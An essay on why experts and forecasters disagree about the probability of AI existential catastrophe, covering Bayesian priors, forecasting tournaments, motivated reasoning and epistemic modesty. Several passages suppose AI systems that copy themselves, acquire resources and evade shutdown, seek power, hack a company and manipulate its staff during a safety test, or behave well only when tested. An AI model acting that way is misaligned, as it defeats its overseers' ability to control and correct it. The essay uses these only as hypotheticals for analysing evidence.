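Experts who know the same facts and trust each other may still disagree because they started from different priors. Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change their estimates, but not which priors they should start with. If strong evidence about AI catastrophe is rare, their estimates could stay roughly the same as their priors for years, even if they reason perfectly.

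At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.12%, and the median concerned participant gave it 20%. These are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of about 208.

### What shared evidence does to the gap

Suppose two people with these credences see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio. Both multiply their odds by the same number, so their odds still differ by a factor of 208 however strong the evidence is, although the gap between their probabilities in percentage points can grow or shrink.

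| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 |

A ratio of 100 is very strong evidence, yet it leaves the two much further apart in percentage points than before. Both responded to the evidence in exactly the same way, though an onlooker might think it had polarised them. They nearly agree only when the evidence is overwhelming, or so reassuring that both think catastrophe very unlikely.

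Weak pieces of evidence can add up to overwhelming evidence. Ten independent observations, each twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024. They would raise the sceptic's probability of catastrophe to 55% and the concerned person's to 99.6%. In a field that produces such observations every month, priors soon matter very little.

### When the same event means different things

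The factor of 208 changes only if the two people assign different likelihood ratios to the same event. If the event doubles the concerned person's odds and halves the sceptic's, the factor grows to about 832. If it doubles the concerned person's odds and multiplies the sceptic's by 20, the factor shrinks to about 21.

Rosenberg and colleagues recorded an extreme case involving the METR question, about whether leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If the answer was yes, the risk estimate of a concerned participant they call Ume would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a dangerous system clever enough to do all this would probably hide it, so a system that openly demonstrated it would probably have the goals its makers intended. A sceptic they call Kim, fearing an AI that spreads like a virus and works in secret, would go from 0.02% to 5% and end up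 more worried than Ume.

People on the same side can differ almost as much. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, estimated the risk depending on whether the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Vincent put the probability of existential catastrophe at 60% if it did and 13.9% if it did not, because AI that useful would probably be dangerous too. Stella's figures were 1% and 19.8%. She had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth on that scale would mean people had kept control.

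The table gives a rougher comparison, based on the groups' medians. For each of these events, it shows the odds of existential catastrophe if the event happens by 2030, divided by the odds if it doesn't.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| METR finds the abilities described above | 1.1 | 10 |
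| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.9 | 50 |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 0.13 | 1.0 |

The two sides would react similarly to the first two events. They differ most over whose change of mind matters. The median sceptic would not react at all if the safety researchers changed their minds. One sceptic explained that if these people hadn't been convincing so far, a change of mind from them was no reason to follow. Even if METR found those abilities, or superforecasters became alarmed, the groups' median odds would still be more than 30 times apart. For these five events, the difference in starting odds matters more than the difference in reactions.

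This comparison is rough, since the medians may come from different people and most of the forecasts took about ten minutes. Participants may also have pictured different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried person may imagine it holding off a powerful government, and a sceptic may imagine something that barely meets the definition. If both saw the same actual event, they might react similarly.

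In Aumann's theorem, a common prior assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, so it fixes the likelihood ratio of every event as well as the starting odds. If two people with the same information disagree about how strongly an event is evidence for or against catastrophe, they have different priors, even if they began with the same credence in catastrophe.

### Two pictures of history

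Many of the participants' disagreements were about more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans, for instance, drove large mammals to extinction on most continents.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The candidates were that AI will wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and that humans will go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent.

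Teshi, a concerned participant, described the two styles of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose that five independent things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 50% chance of going wrong. The probability of extinction is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Suppose instead that five independent things must all go *right* for humanity to survive, and each has a 50% chance of going right. The probability of extinction is then about 97%. People who find it natural to list the steps to disaster will therefore tend to get lower numbers than people who list the steps to safety.

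The two groups also differed in how much they trusted long theoretical arguments. Blake, a sceptic, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought comparisons with past events were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, and preferred to argue about AI directly.

This may not reflect a general difference in outlook. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group might trust such arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a long argument, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third agreed but thought this was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are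 usually wrong even when they are needed. The study covered only one subject, so it can't show whether the difference is general. The researchers would like to know whether the same people would disagree in the same way about something else.

### Are these priors or conclusions?

Each picture summarises a great deal of history, so although it serves as a prior for new evidence about AI, it is also a conclusion from earlier evidence, and people can argue about it. At least one participant changed theirs. This concerned participant had relied on how often *Homo sapiens* drove other human species to extinction. They then found evidence that the record was less bleak than they had thought, and lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.7.

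Such cases are probably uncommon. Most people in this debate already know that technologies tend to spread slowly and that humans have wiped out many animal species. They disagree, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did, about which fact is the better guide to AI, and learning more about extinct mammals would not settle that disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups "started with different priors" and then got little new evidence from discussion, so it may not be surprising that their forecasts hardly changed. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure anyone's prior. The participants gave their first forecasts after years of reading and work, so those forecasts already reflected a lot of evidence. Different priors are one possible explanation for the disagreement that remained after eight weeks of discussion.

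The researchers also don't know why people favour one picture over the other, though they mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. The sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. This evidence is thin, as it comes from only 22 people. But if temperament did explain the choice, Hanson's argument about the origin of priors would apply, and neither side should treat its starting point as information about AI.

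### Why evidence is scarce

AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so nobody can count past cases. For new situations, forecasters often choose a *reference class*, a set of similar past events whose frequency gives a starting estimate. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no usable reference class, though they accept that this is a matter of degree. Forecasters could have compared a possible Greek exit from the euro to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency changes. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply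 that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. No recorded asteroid has threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power a human brain uses and when machines will have as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this approach much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates. The approach also does not address whether people could control such machines.

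That leaves personal judgement, which other people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

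Their conclusion that nobody could detect such an error is too strong. The number of questions needed is so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred and answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough, and somebody could run that test. It would still be hard to tell whether skill at predicting, for instance, rare industrial accidents carries over to AI.

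### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly reflect people's priors, because there is so little evidence that could change them. They think governments should therefore not restrict AI development because of these forecasts. They argue that a government in a liberal democracy has to justify limits on people's freedom, and that a guess expressed as a probability doesn't justify them. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

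Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2023 collaboration and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the numbers in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued that words like "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer, and that numbers let people track how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasting without an obvious reference class, but those forecasters had fresh news every day and learned the answer within weeks, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither advantage.

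Hickman also described how one event could affect two people differently. A sceptic puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had thought such an attack 1% likely, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had thought it 80% likely, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

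The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand should already have an estimate of at least one in 100,000. Hickman calls the sceptic's change tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is thousandfold. She is still right that an event moves the person who did not expect it much more than the person who did, so the evidence most likely to bring opponents together is an event that only one of them predicted.

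One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned how they could claim that nobody can estimate the risk from AI, yet be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. Another reader argued that a low estimate may assume a strong response, so it doesn't show that a response is unnecessary. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would divert it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but the engineers would still have to do the work.

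Narayanan and Kapoor make a reasonable case about who has to justify a restriction, but it does not support the sceptics' estimate. Evidence too weak to support 20% is also too weak to support 0.12%, and a person who sets both aside still needs another basis for deciding which precautions are worth taking.

### Who has been right so far?

Four of the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025 were about AI benchmarks or competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

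| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results favours the experts' expectations by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the factors gives about 65, but that overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same surprise that AI improved faster than people expected.

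The experts did worse on green technology, where progress was slower than forecast. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.6 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

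The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly also did well overall. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of forecasting no change or extending current trends. The comparison favoured these rules, since many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. The record therefore supports the sceptics' assumption as a general rule, but also the concerned group's claim that AI may be an exception.

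None of this shows whose view of the long run is better. Among the tournament's participants, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. This could be because long-run estimates depend on priors that short-run questions hardly test, or because the measurement was noisy. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the most and least accurate groups differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, so the study might have missed a real relationship.

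### Does newer evidence move people?

Experts do change their minds about how important AI will be. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a question about this, first in the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists used a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

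Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap therefore roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Panel members answered a survey rather than debating each other, so the most likely cause is that both groups had watched AI improve. Individuals varied more than the averages suggest. About 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

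This is some of the best evidence against the idea that experts are stuck with their priors. However, a high number on the scale can mean a very good outcome or a very bad one, so two people could come to agree that AI matters as much as agriculture and still disagree completely about whether it will kill everyone. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

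Evidence about how AI systems behave seems more relevant to that question, but it is easier to interpret in different ways. Suppose an AI model hacks into a real company's computers during a safety test and tries to manipulate the company's staff. The developers notice and stop it before anyone is hurt, and their next model does this less often.

A concerned researcher and a sceptic could agree on every fact and still draw opposite conclusions. The researcher could point out that the model attacked real people, and that the next one may have learned to behave well only in tests. The sceptic could point out that the developers caught the problem in time and that the next model was better. LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe in much this way.

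James, a sceptic in the 2023 collaboration, reasoned this way about the METR question, writing that the dangerous abilities might exist only in a weak form and that finding them would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. The collaboration also asked about disabling a power-seeking system. It counted hacking and manipulating people as power-seeking, so the answer would be "yes" if the developers of this imaginary model tried to disable it after the attack, provided it had cost at least $10 million to develop. But even after a "yes", the median sceptic expected their estimate to be only 0.2%. A sceptic whose estimate barely changed after hearing about such an attack would therefore not necessarily be ignoring evidence.

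### What would count against the priors explanation?

If priors dominate, people who see the same new evidence should keep roughly the same ratio between their odds, apart from differences in how they interpret it. Surveying the same people about the same catastrophe every year could test this. If the ratio between the odds of those who began near 20% and those who began near 0.1% shrank steadily, without the two groups debating each other, priors would be losing influence. A smaller gap in percentage points would not be enough to show this, because that gap also shrinks when everyone becomes less worried.

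Researchers could also test whether people's pictures of history affect their estimates as much as they seem to, by giving people from both sides new findings about past extinctions or the spread of past technologies and asking for their estimates again. If many people changed their estimates as much as the participant who had looked into extinct human species, their starting points would be conclusions that evidence can change. Researchers could also ask people which reference class they find most convincing. If two people chose the same one and their estimates still differed by a factor of 200, something other than the choice of reference class would have to explain the difference.

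Another sign would be a link between accuracy and views on risk when more of the forecasts have results. One question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The tournament's experts gave this a 9% chance and its superforecasters 1%. The 2023 groups were even further apart on whether METR would find those dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, with medians of 25% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics. A "yes" would favour the concerned group's expectations by a factor of 25, but a "no" would favour the sceptics' by a factor of only about 1.3. If the sceptics are right, it will therefore take many separate predictions of this kind to persuade the concerned group.

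## Does motivated reasoning explain the split?

Motivated reasoning occurs when what a person wants to be true, or gains from believing, influences what they conclude. It could keep two experts from agreeing even if they shared a prior and had seen the same evidence, because each would be less critical of the arguments they liked. Each side accuses the other of something like this, but the accusation is only worth making if the accuser would accept being judged by the same test.

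### Who gains from which belief?

People who build AI earn salaries and often own shares that could lose value if governments stopped the most advanced work. Their pride is also at stake. Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that it is painful to think one's work may have contributed to something very destructive, and that people tend to take comfort in reassuring arguments instead.

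People who warn about AI have interests too. Philanthropists in the effective altruism movement pay for research on AI safety. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how the movement tries to reshape whole fields of expertise. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, which later paid for the 2023 collaboration, recommended more than $170 million in grants to organisations working on advanced AI, pandemics, criminal justice and animal welfare. Effective altruists also meet at conferences, talk on their own forums and sometimes share houses, so a safety researcher who stopped worrying about AI could lose friends as well as a grant.

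A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that safety researchers had more at stake than superforecasters. If the researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, and stories of doom and salvation give people a sense of meaning. Superforecasters, the reader argued, would lose little by raising their risk estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

Forecasters have a stake in the answer too. They are known for restraint, and the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had already defended their low estimates in writing. A low forecast of extinction is also safe for their reputations, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to hold the forecast against them.

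Motives prove little by themselves, because it is easy to think of one for any opinion. Meindertsma and Ivanov, in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, discuss psychological reasons for dismissing AI risk and also for being a "doomer". (Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety.)

### What would bias predict?

If unshared evidence explains the split, people who change jobs should change their views only because of what they learn in the new job. If different priors explain it, they should mostly keep their views.

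If motivated reasoning explains the split, we would expect people to adopt a new employer's view without learning anything new, to look for flaws in unwelcome arguments but accept welcome ones with little scrutiny, and to side with their own group even when its members have no special knowledge.

### Do opinions follow the employer?

The best test would record researchers' estimates before and after they change jobs. Surveys that compare people in different jobs are a weaker substitute.

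For the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups differed less about AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years, which 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected to be positive.

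Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, in which the gap is larger on the question about employers' own conduct. But company staff also know more about how companies behave, and people who distrust companies are less likely to join one. The gap between men and women was larger than either of these gaps. 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and pay is unlikely to explain most of that difference.

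Field surveyed participants more directly about catastrophe. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
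| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but slightly less dismissive on the other three statements. If commercial pay were the main cause of scepticism, the two groups should differ much more. The big difference on the first three statements is between safety researchers and everyone else. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers and fewer than 20 people from industry, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of pay.

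Field also found that people's beliefs matched their preferences. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. Wishful thinking would produce this result, but so would sound reasoning, since a person who thinks an off switch will work has less reason to delay AGI.

### Changing one's mind at a cost

Bengio's own case is the best documented. He had worked on AI for decades, since 1986, when he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He understood the argument but continued his research, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that it would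 take 5 to 20 years, and he had concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Neither pride in his work nor a wish for comfort can explain why he became worried.

Motivated reasoning may help explain why Bengio took so long to worry about AI risk. An argument that hadn't changed his plans in 2019 alarmed him in 2023. But he had also learned something in between, and someone who expects human-level AI in a century can reasonably leave the problem for later. People who have changed their minds may also be too quick to blame their old opinion on bias. Bengio doesn't claim to be free of bias now. He writes of his love for his baby grandchild, which could push his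 estimate of the risk up, and he asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His opinion led him to leave his job, which is the reverse of what motivated reasoning predicts. LeCun dismissed the risk both at Meta and after leaving. These cases count against the idea that employers decide what researchers think, but famous scientists with secure reputations are the people employers can influence least.

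The two conversions are also not independent evidence. Bengio credits Hinton with clearly explaining that human-level AI would soon become superhuman because computers can pass knowledge to one another far faster than people can by speaking.

Comparable accounts by prominent researchers who gave up a strong fear of extinction are harder to find. This is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, because someone who stops worrying has less reason to announce it. There are smaller moves in that direction. Three concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration lowered their estimates because of the public and political response to AI. They accepted good news, but this news also suggested that warnings like theirs were working, so accepting it was unlikely to hurt their pride much.

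### Do people scrutinise unwelcome arguments harder?

Bengio's search for ChatGPT's failures is one example of unequal scrutiny. Field's survey may contain another. Field asked participants what they found most implausible or problematic about a passage they had just read, and one complained that the United States was restricting AI development while enemy nations overtook it. That objection is to a policy and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

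These are anecdotes, and neither main study could test the idea properly, because Field gave nobody an essay arguing that the risk is small and the 2023 collaboration didn't give the concerned group a sceptical reading list.

A fairer test would give both sides two short arguments with the same flaw, one concluding that AI is dangerous and the other that it is safe. If people mostly found the flaw in the argument whose conclusion they disliked, differences in the two sides' evidence about AI could not explain this pattern.

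### Is following one's peers tribal?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the most informative question for each group, among those that would be answered by 2030, was whether people like its members would change their minds. They scored each question by how much a participant would learn from its answer, as a percentage of what the participant would learn from knowing for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

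| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates? | 0% | 2.43% |

This may be a sensible use of evidence, even though it looks like tribal loyalty. Suppose a sceptic thinks superforecasters would be 50% likely to become alarmed if strong new evidence of danger appeared, and 1% likely otherwise. Their alarm would then favour the existence of such evidence by a likelihood ratio of 50, and the sceptic could respond before learning what the evidence was. If the same sceptic thinks safety researchers change their minds for unconvincing reasons, a change by them would be much weaker evidence.

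Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than social pressure, though they could not separate the two. One sceptic seemed interested in the safety researchers' reasons, saying that the right response to them would depend on why they had changed their minds. Open hostility was uncommon. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group.

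A whole group can still fail to update when its members follow their peers. If every superforecaster waits for the median estimate to change, it will not change until some of them act on their own evidence. People who read the same things also tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers could test for social pressure by comparing signed forecasts with anonymous ones. New information should affect both equally, whereas fear of disappointing friends should mostly affect the signed ones.

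### Who joins which field?

People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to become safety researchers, so a consensus among them partly reflects who joined the field. The same is true of people who build AI, because those who think it might kill everyone have a reason to work on something else.

Suppose 1,000 young researchers hear the arguments. Among those who find them convincing, 50% go into safety and 10% go into building AI. Among the rest, 2% go into safety and 50% go into building AI. The table shows the results if the arguments convince 20% or 40% of the 1,000.

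| Convinced, of all who heard the arguments | Convinced, among safety researchers | Unconvinced, among builders |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 95% |
| 40% | 94% | 88% |

In both cases, large majorities in the two fields hold opposite views, although nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind to suit an employer. Doubling the share of people convinced hardly changes the consensus in either field. An outsider would learn much more from the first column, which counts everyone who considered the arguments, including those who then went into medicine or law.

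Some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI and want to make it safer, which helps explain why researchers such as Hubinger and Nanda give high risk estimates while working for companies that build it.

Selection can also be strong at a single event. Kestin and Soares adapted their Harvard question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose mean answer was 16.2%. The Harvard audience's mean was 50.5% before the talk began, so the speakers cannot have caused the difference. Selection is only part of the explanation, though, because the wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since the survey.

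Temperament may also affect who joins, since the 2023 collaboration pointed to possible differences in conscientiousness and openness. But the sceptics could be more conscientious because careless people seldom finish the hundreds of forecasts needed to become superforecasters. The researchers did not report a personality test for either group. Even a real difference in personality would not show motivated reasoning, because a cautious person does not necessarily gain anything from a cautious conclusion.

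### Does bias matter if the arguments are sound?

An expert's bias does not make their argument unsound, so it matters little when people can check the argument themselves. But arguments about AI catastrophe rely on premises whose plausibility people have to judge, such as "engineers will probably notice the problem in time". An outsider who accepts an expert's judgement on such a premise is relying on testimony, and a likely bias is a reason to give that testimony less weight.

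Bias can also affect which arguments exist. If donors pay for research into how AI might go wrong and companies pay for publicity about how well it is going, the number of arguments on each side partly reflects the money available. An outsider should then judge each side by its best arguments rather than by how many it has.

### How much of the gap could bias explain?

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, one group's median was 20% and the other's was 0.12%, a difference in odds of a factor of about 208. If bias caused the whole difference by raising one group's odds and lowering the other's by the same factor, that factor would be about 14, the square root of 208. Without bias, both medians would have been about 1.7%.

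A smaller bias would still be serious. If motivated reasoning had doubled the concerned group's odds and halved the sceptics', removing it would change the medians to about 11% and 0.24%, and the odds would still differ by a factor of 52.

No study has measured the size of the bias on either side. Being paid to build AI probably explains little of this gap, because nine of the 11 sceptics were generalist forecasters and academics in Field's survey were about as sceptical as people in industry. Identity and loyalty to peers could matter more, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal or can be explained equally well without bias. That evidence also gives no good reason to think one side is more biased. Anyone who blames the whole gap on the other side's bias has to explain how it distorted estimates 208-fold among people who had spent eight weeks hearing the opposing case and could repeat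 it accurately.

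## How far should one move on learning that experts disagree?

Nobody knows how much private evidence, different priors and bias each contribute to the disagreement, but people still have to decide what to believe and do. A researcher in the dispute can weigh other people's estimates against their own reasons, whereas an outsider may have only the estimates. Someone making a practical decision, such as whether to release or regulate a model, also has to consider what other people might do.

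### If you are one of the experts

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally qualified person. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them and should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, he would expect smaller errors from averaging their estimates than from always siding with one of them.

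Lewis asks why Adam should do anything different. Adam has reasons that Oliver lacks, but those reasons already produced his 80%, so using them again to raise the average would count them twice. The argument gets stronger in larger groups. If people's errors are independent and centred on zero, the average of 100 guesses typically has a tenth of the error of a single guess. AI researchers read and influence one another, so their errors are probably not independent.

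Yudkowsky gave the opposing case in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he uses the term "modest epistemology" for arguments such as the claim that if the Bank of Japan's policy looks foolish to you, you have probably missed something its economists understand. His main objection is that modesty makes people ignore evidence. Bayes' rule requires you to use everything you know, including what you know about your own reasoning. A modest person asks only how reliable people who *think* they reason well are, and that group includes cranks. By the same logic, Yudkowsky argues, you should now believe there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep, because dreamers usually think they are awake too.

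He also doubts that anyone is modest consistently. Most people believe in God, yet an atheist who was defending modesty to him refused to defer to them. Lewis answers that most believers did not reach their belief independently, and he puts the probability that God exists at 10%. But deciding whose opinions are independent takes judgement, and Lewis concedes that this starts to look like forming your own view of the question.

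Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent about two months writing a script to teach people not to be swayed by money and effort they had already spent. His colleague Anna Salamon understood his reasons but still advised him to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed, and he concluded that she was as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. He became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Concerned and sceptical AI researchers rarely get such evidence about each other's judgment.

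Lewis's best reply to anyone who claims an exception is to ask, "How are you better?" Showing that other experts are biased isn't enough, because you may have the same bias, and they may still know more. Yudkowsky's best reply is that you sometimes have a good answer to this question, and should use it when you do. A reasonable test is whether Oliver would accept the answer. A researcher with a better record on similar questions, or whose opponents keep misstating a central argument, has a reason to move less. A researcher who can say only that their own arguments seem stronger should move further, since the other side says the same.

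By this test, most people on both sides of the AI dispute should move at least a little, but it is hard to know what estimate they should move to. Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe the relevant experts if they agree, and otherwise to have little confidence in any answer. On a yes-or-no question, however, having low confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe means having high confidence that it won't. The rule counts against both 0.12% and 99% but doesn't provide an alternative. It may also be unclear which experts are relevant. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes.

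Modesty also seems to undermine itself, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject a version as strong as Lewis's. Lewis makes an exception for modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, finds such an exception hard to justify, since philosophers are no more reliable about modesty than about anything else. He argues instead that a person can rationally keep forming beliefs modestly while doubting that this is the right way to form them.

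### Reporting two numbers

If every researcher followed Lewis's advice and announced only their adjusted estimate, the group would lose information. Suppose Charlie joins Adam and Beatrice and, like Beatrice, leans towards 40%. The average of their three independent estimates is about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam and reports only that, the average is 60%, because it counts Adam's estimate one and a half times.

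Lewis's remedy is to distinguish two credences. Beatrice can say that the probability is 40% *by her lights*, and 60% *all things considered*, after allowing for Adam's opinion. The first number is usually more useful to other people, who can do their own averaging, but she should bet using the second.

This also answers the worry that modest researchers would stop having new ideas. A sceptic can spend years developing the case for 0.1% while accepting that the safest overall estimate is higher. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks that, as dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour. Survey respondents asked only for "your probability" of AI catastrophe may give a mixture of independent views and overall estimates, so independent opinions could vary more than the results suggest.

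### If you have no view of your own

Suppose an outsider knows only that the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and decides to choose an estimate between the two. They could combine the numbers in several ways.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10.1% |
| Average the logarithms of the odds | 1.7% |
| Multiply the odds | 0.03% |

Averaging the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to the square-root method that Rosenberg and colleagues used for Blake and Yael. Here it gives odds of about 1/58.

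The plain average is correct if the outsider thinks one of the two estimates is right but has no idea which. Averaging log odds makes more sense if both sides have the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by a random factor, with an overestimate by a factor of fourteen as likely as an underestimate by the same factor.

Multiplying the odds assumes that the two sides have entirely separate evidence and both started from 50%. From 50%, even the concerned side's estimate of 20% is evidence against catastrophe, so the result is lower than either estimate. If they shared a different prior, the outsider should divide the product by the prior odds, which gives 2.9% for a prior of 1% and 23% for a prior of 0.1%.

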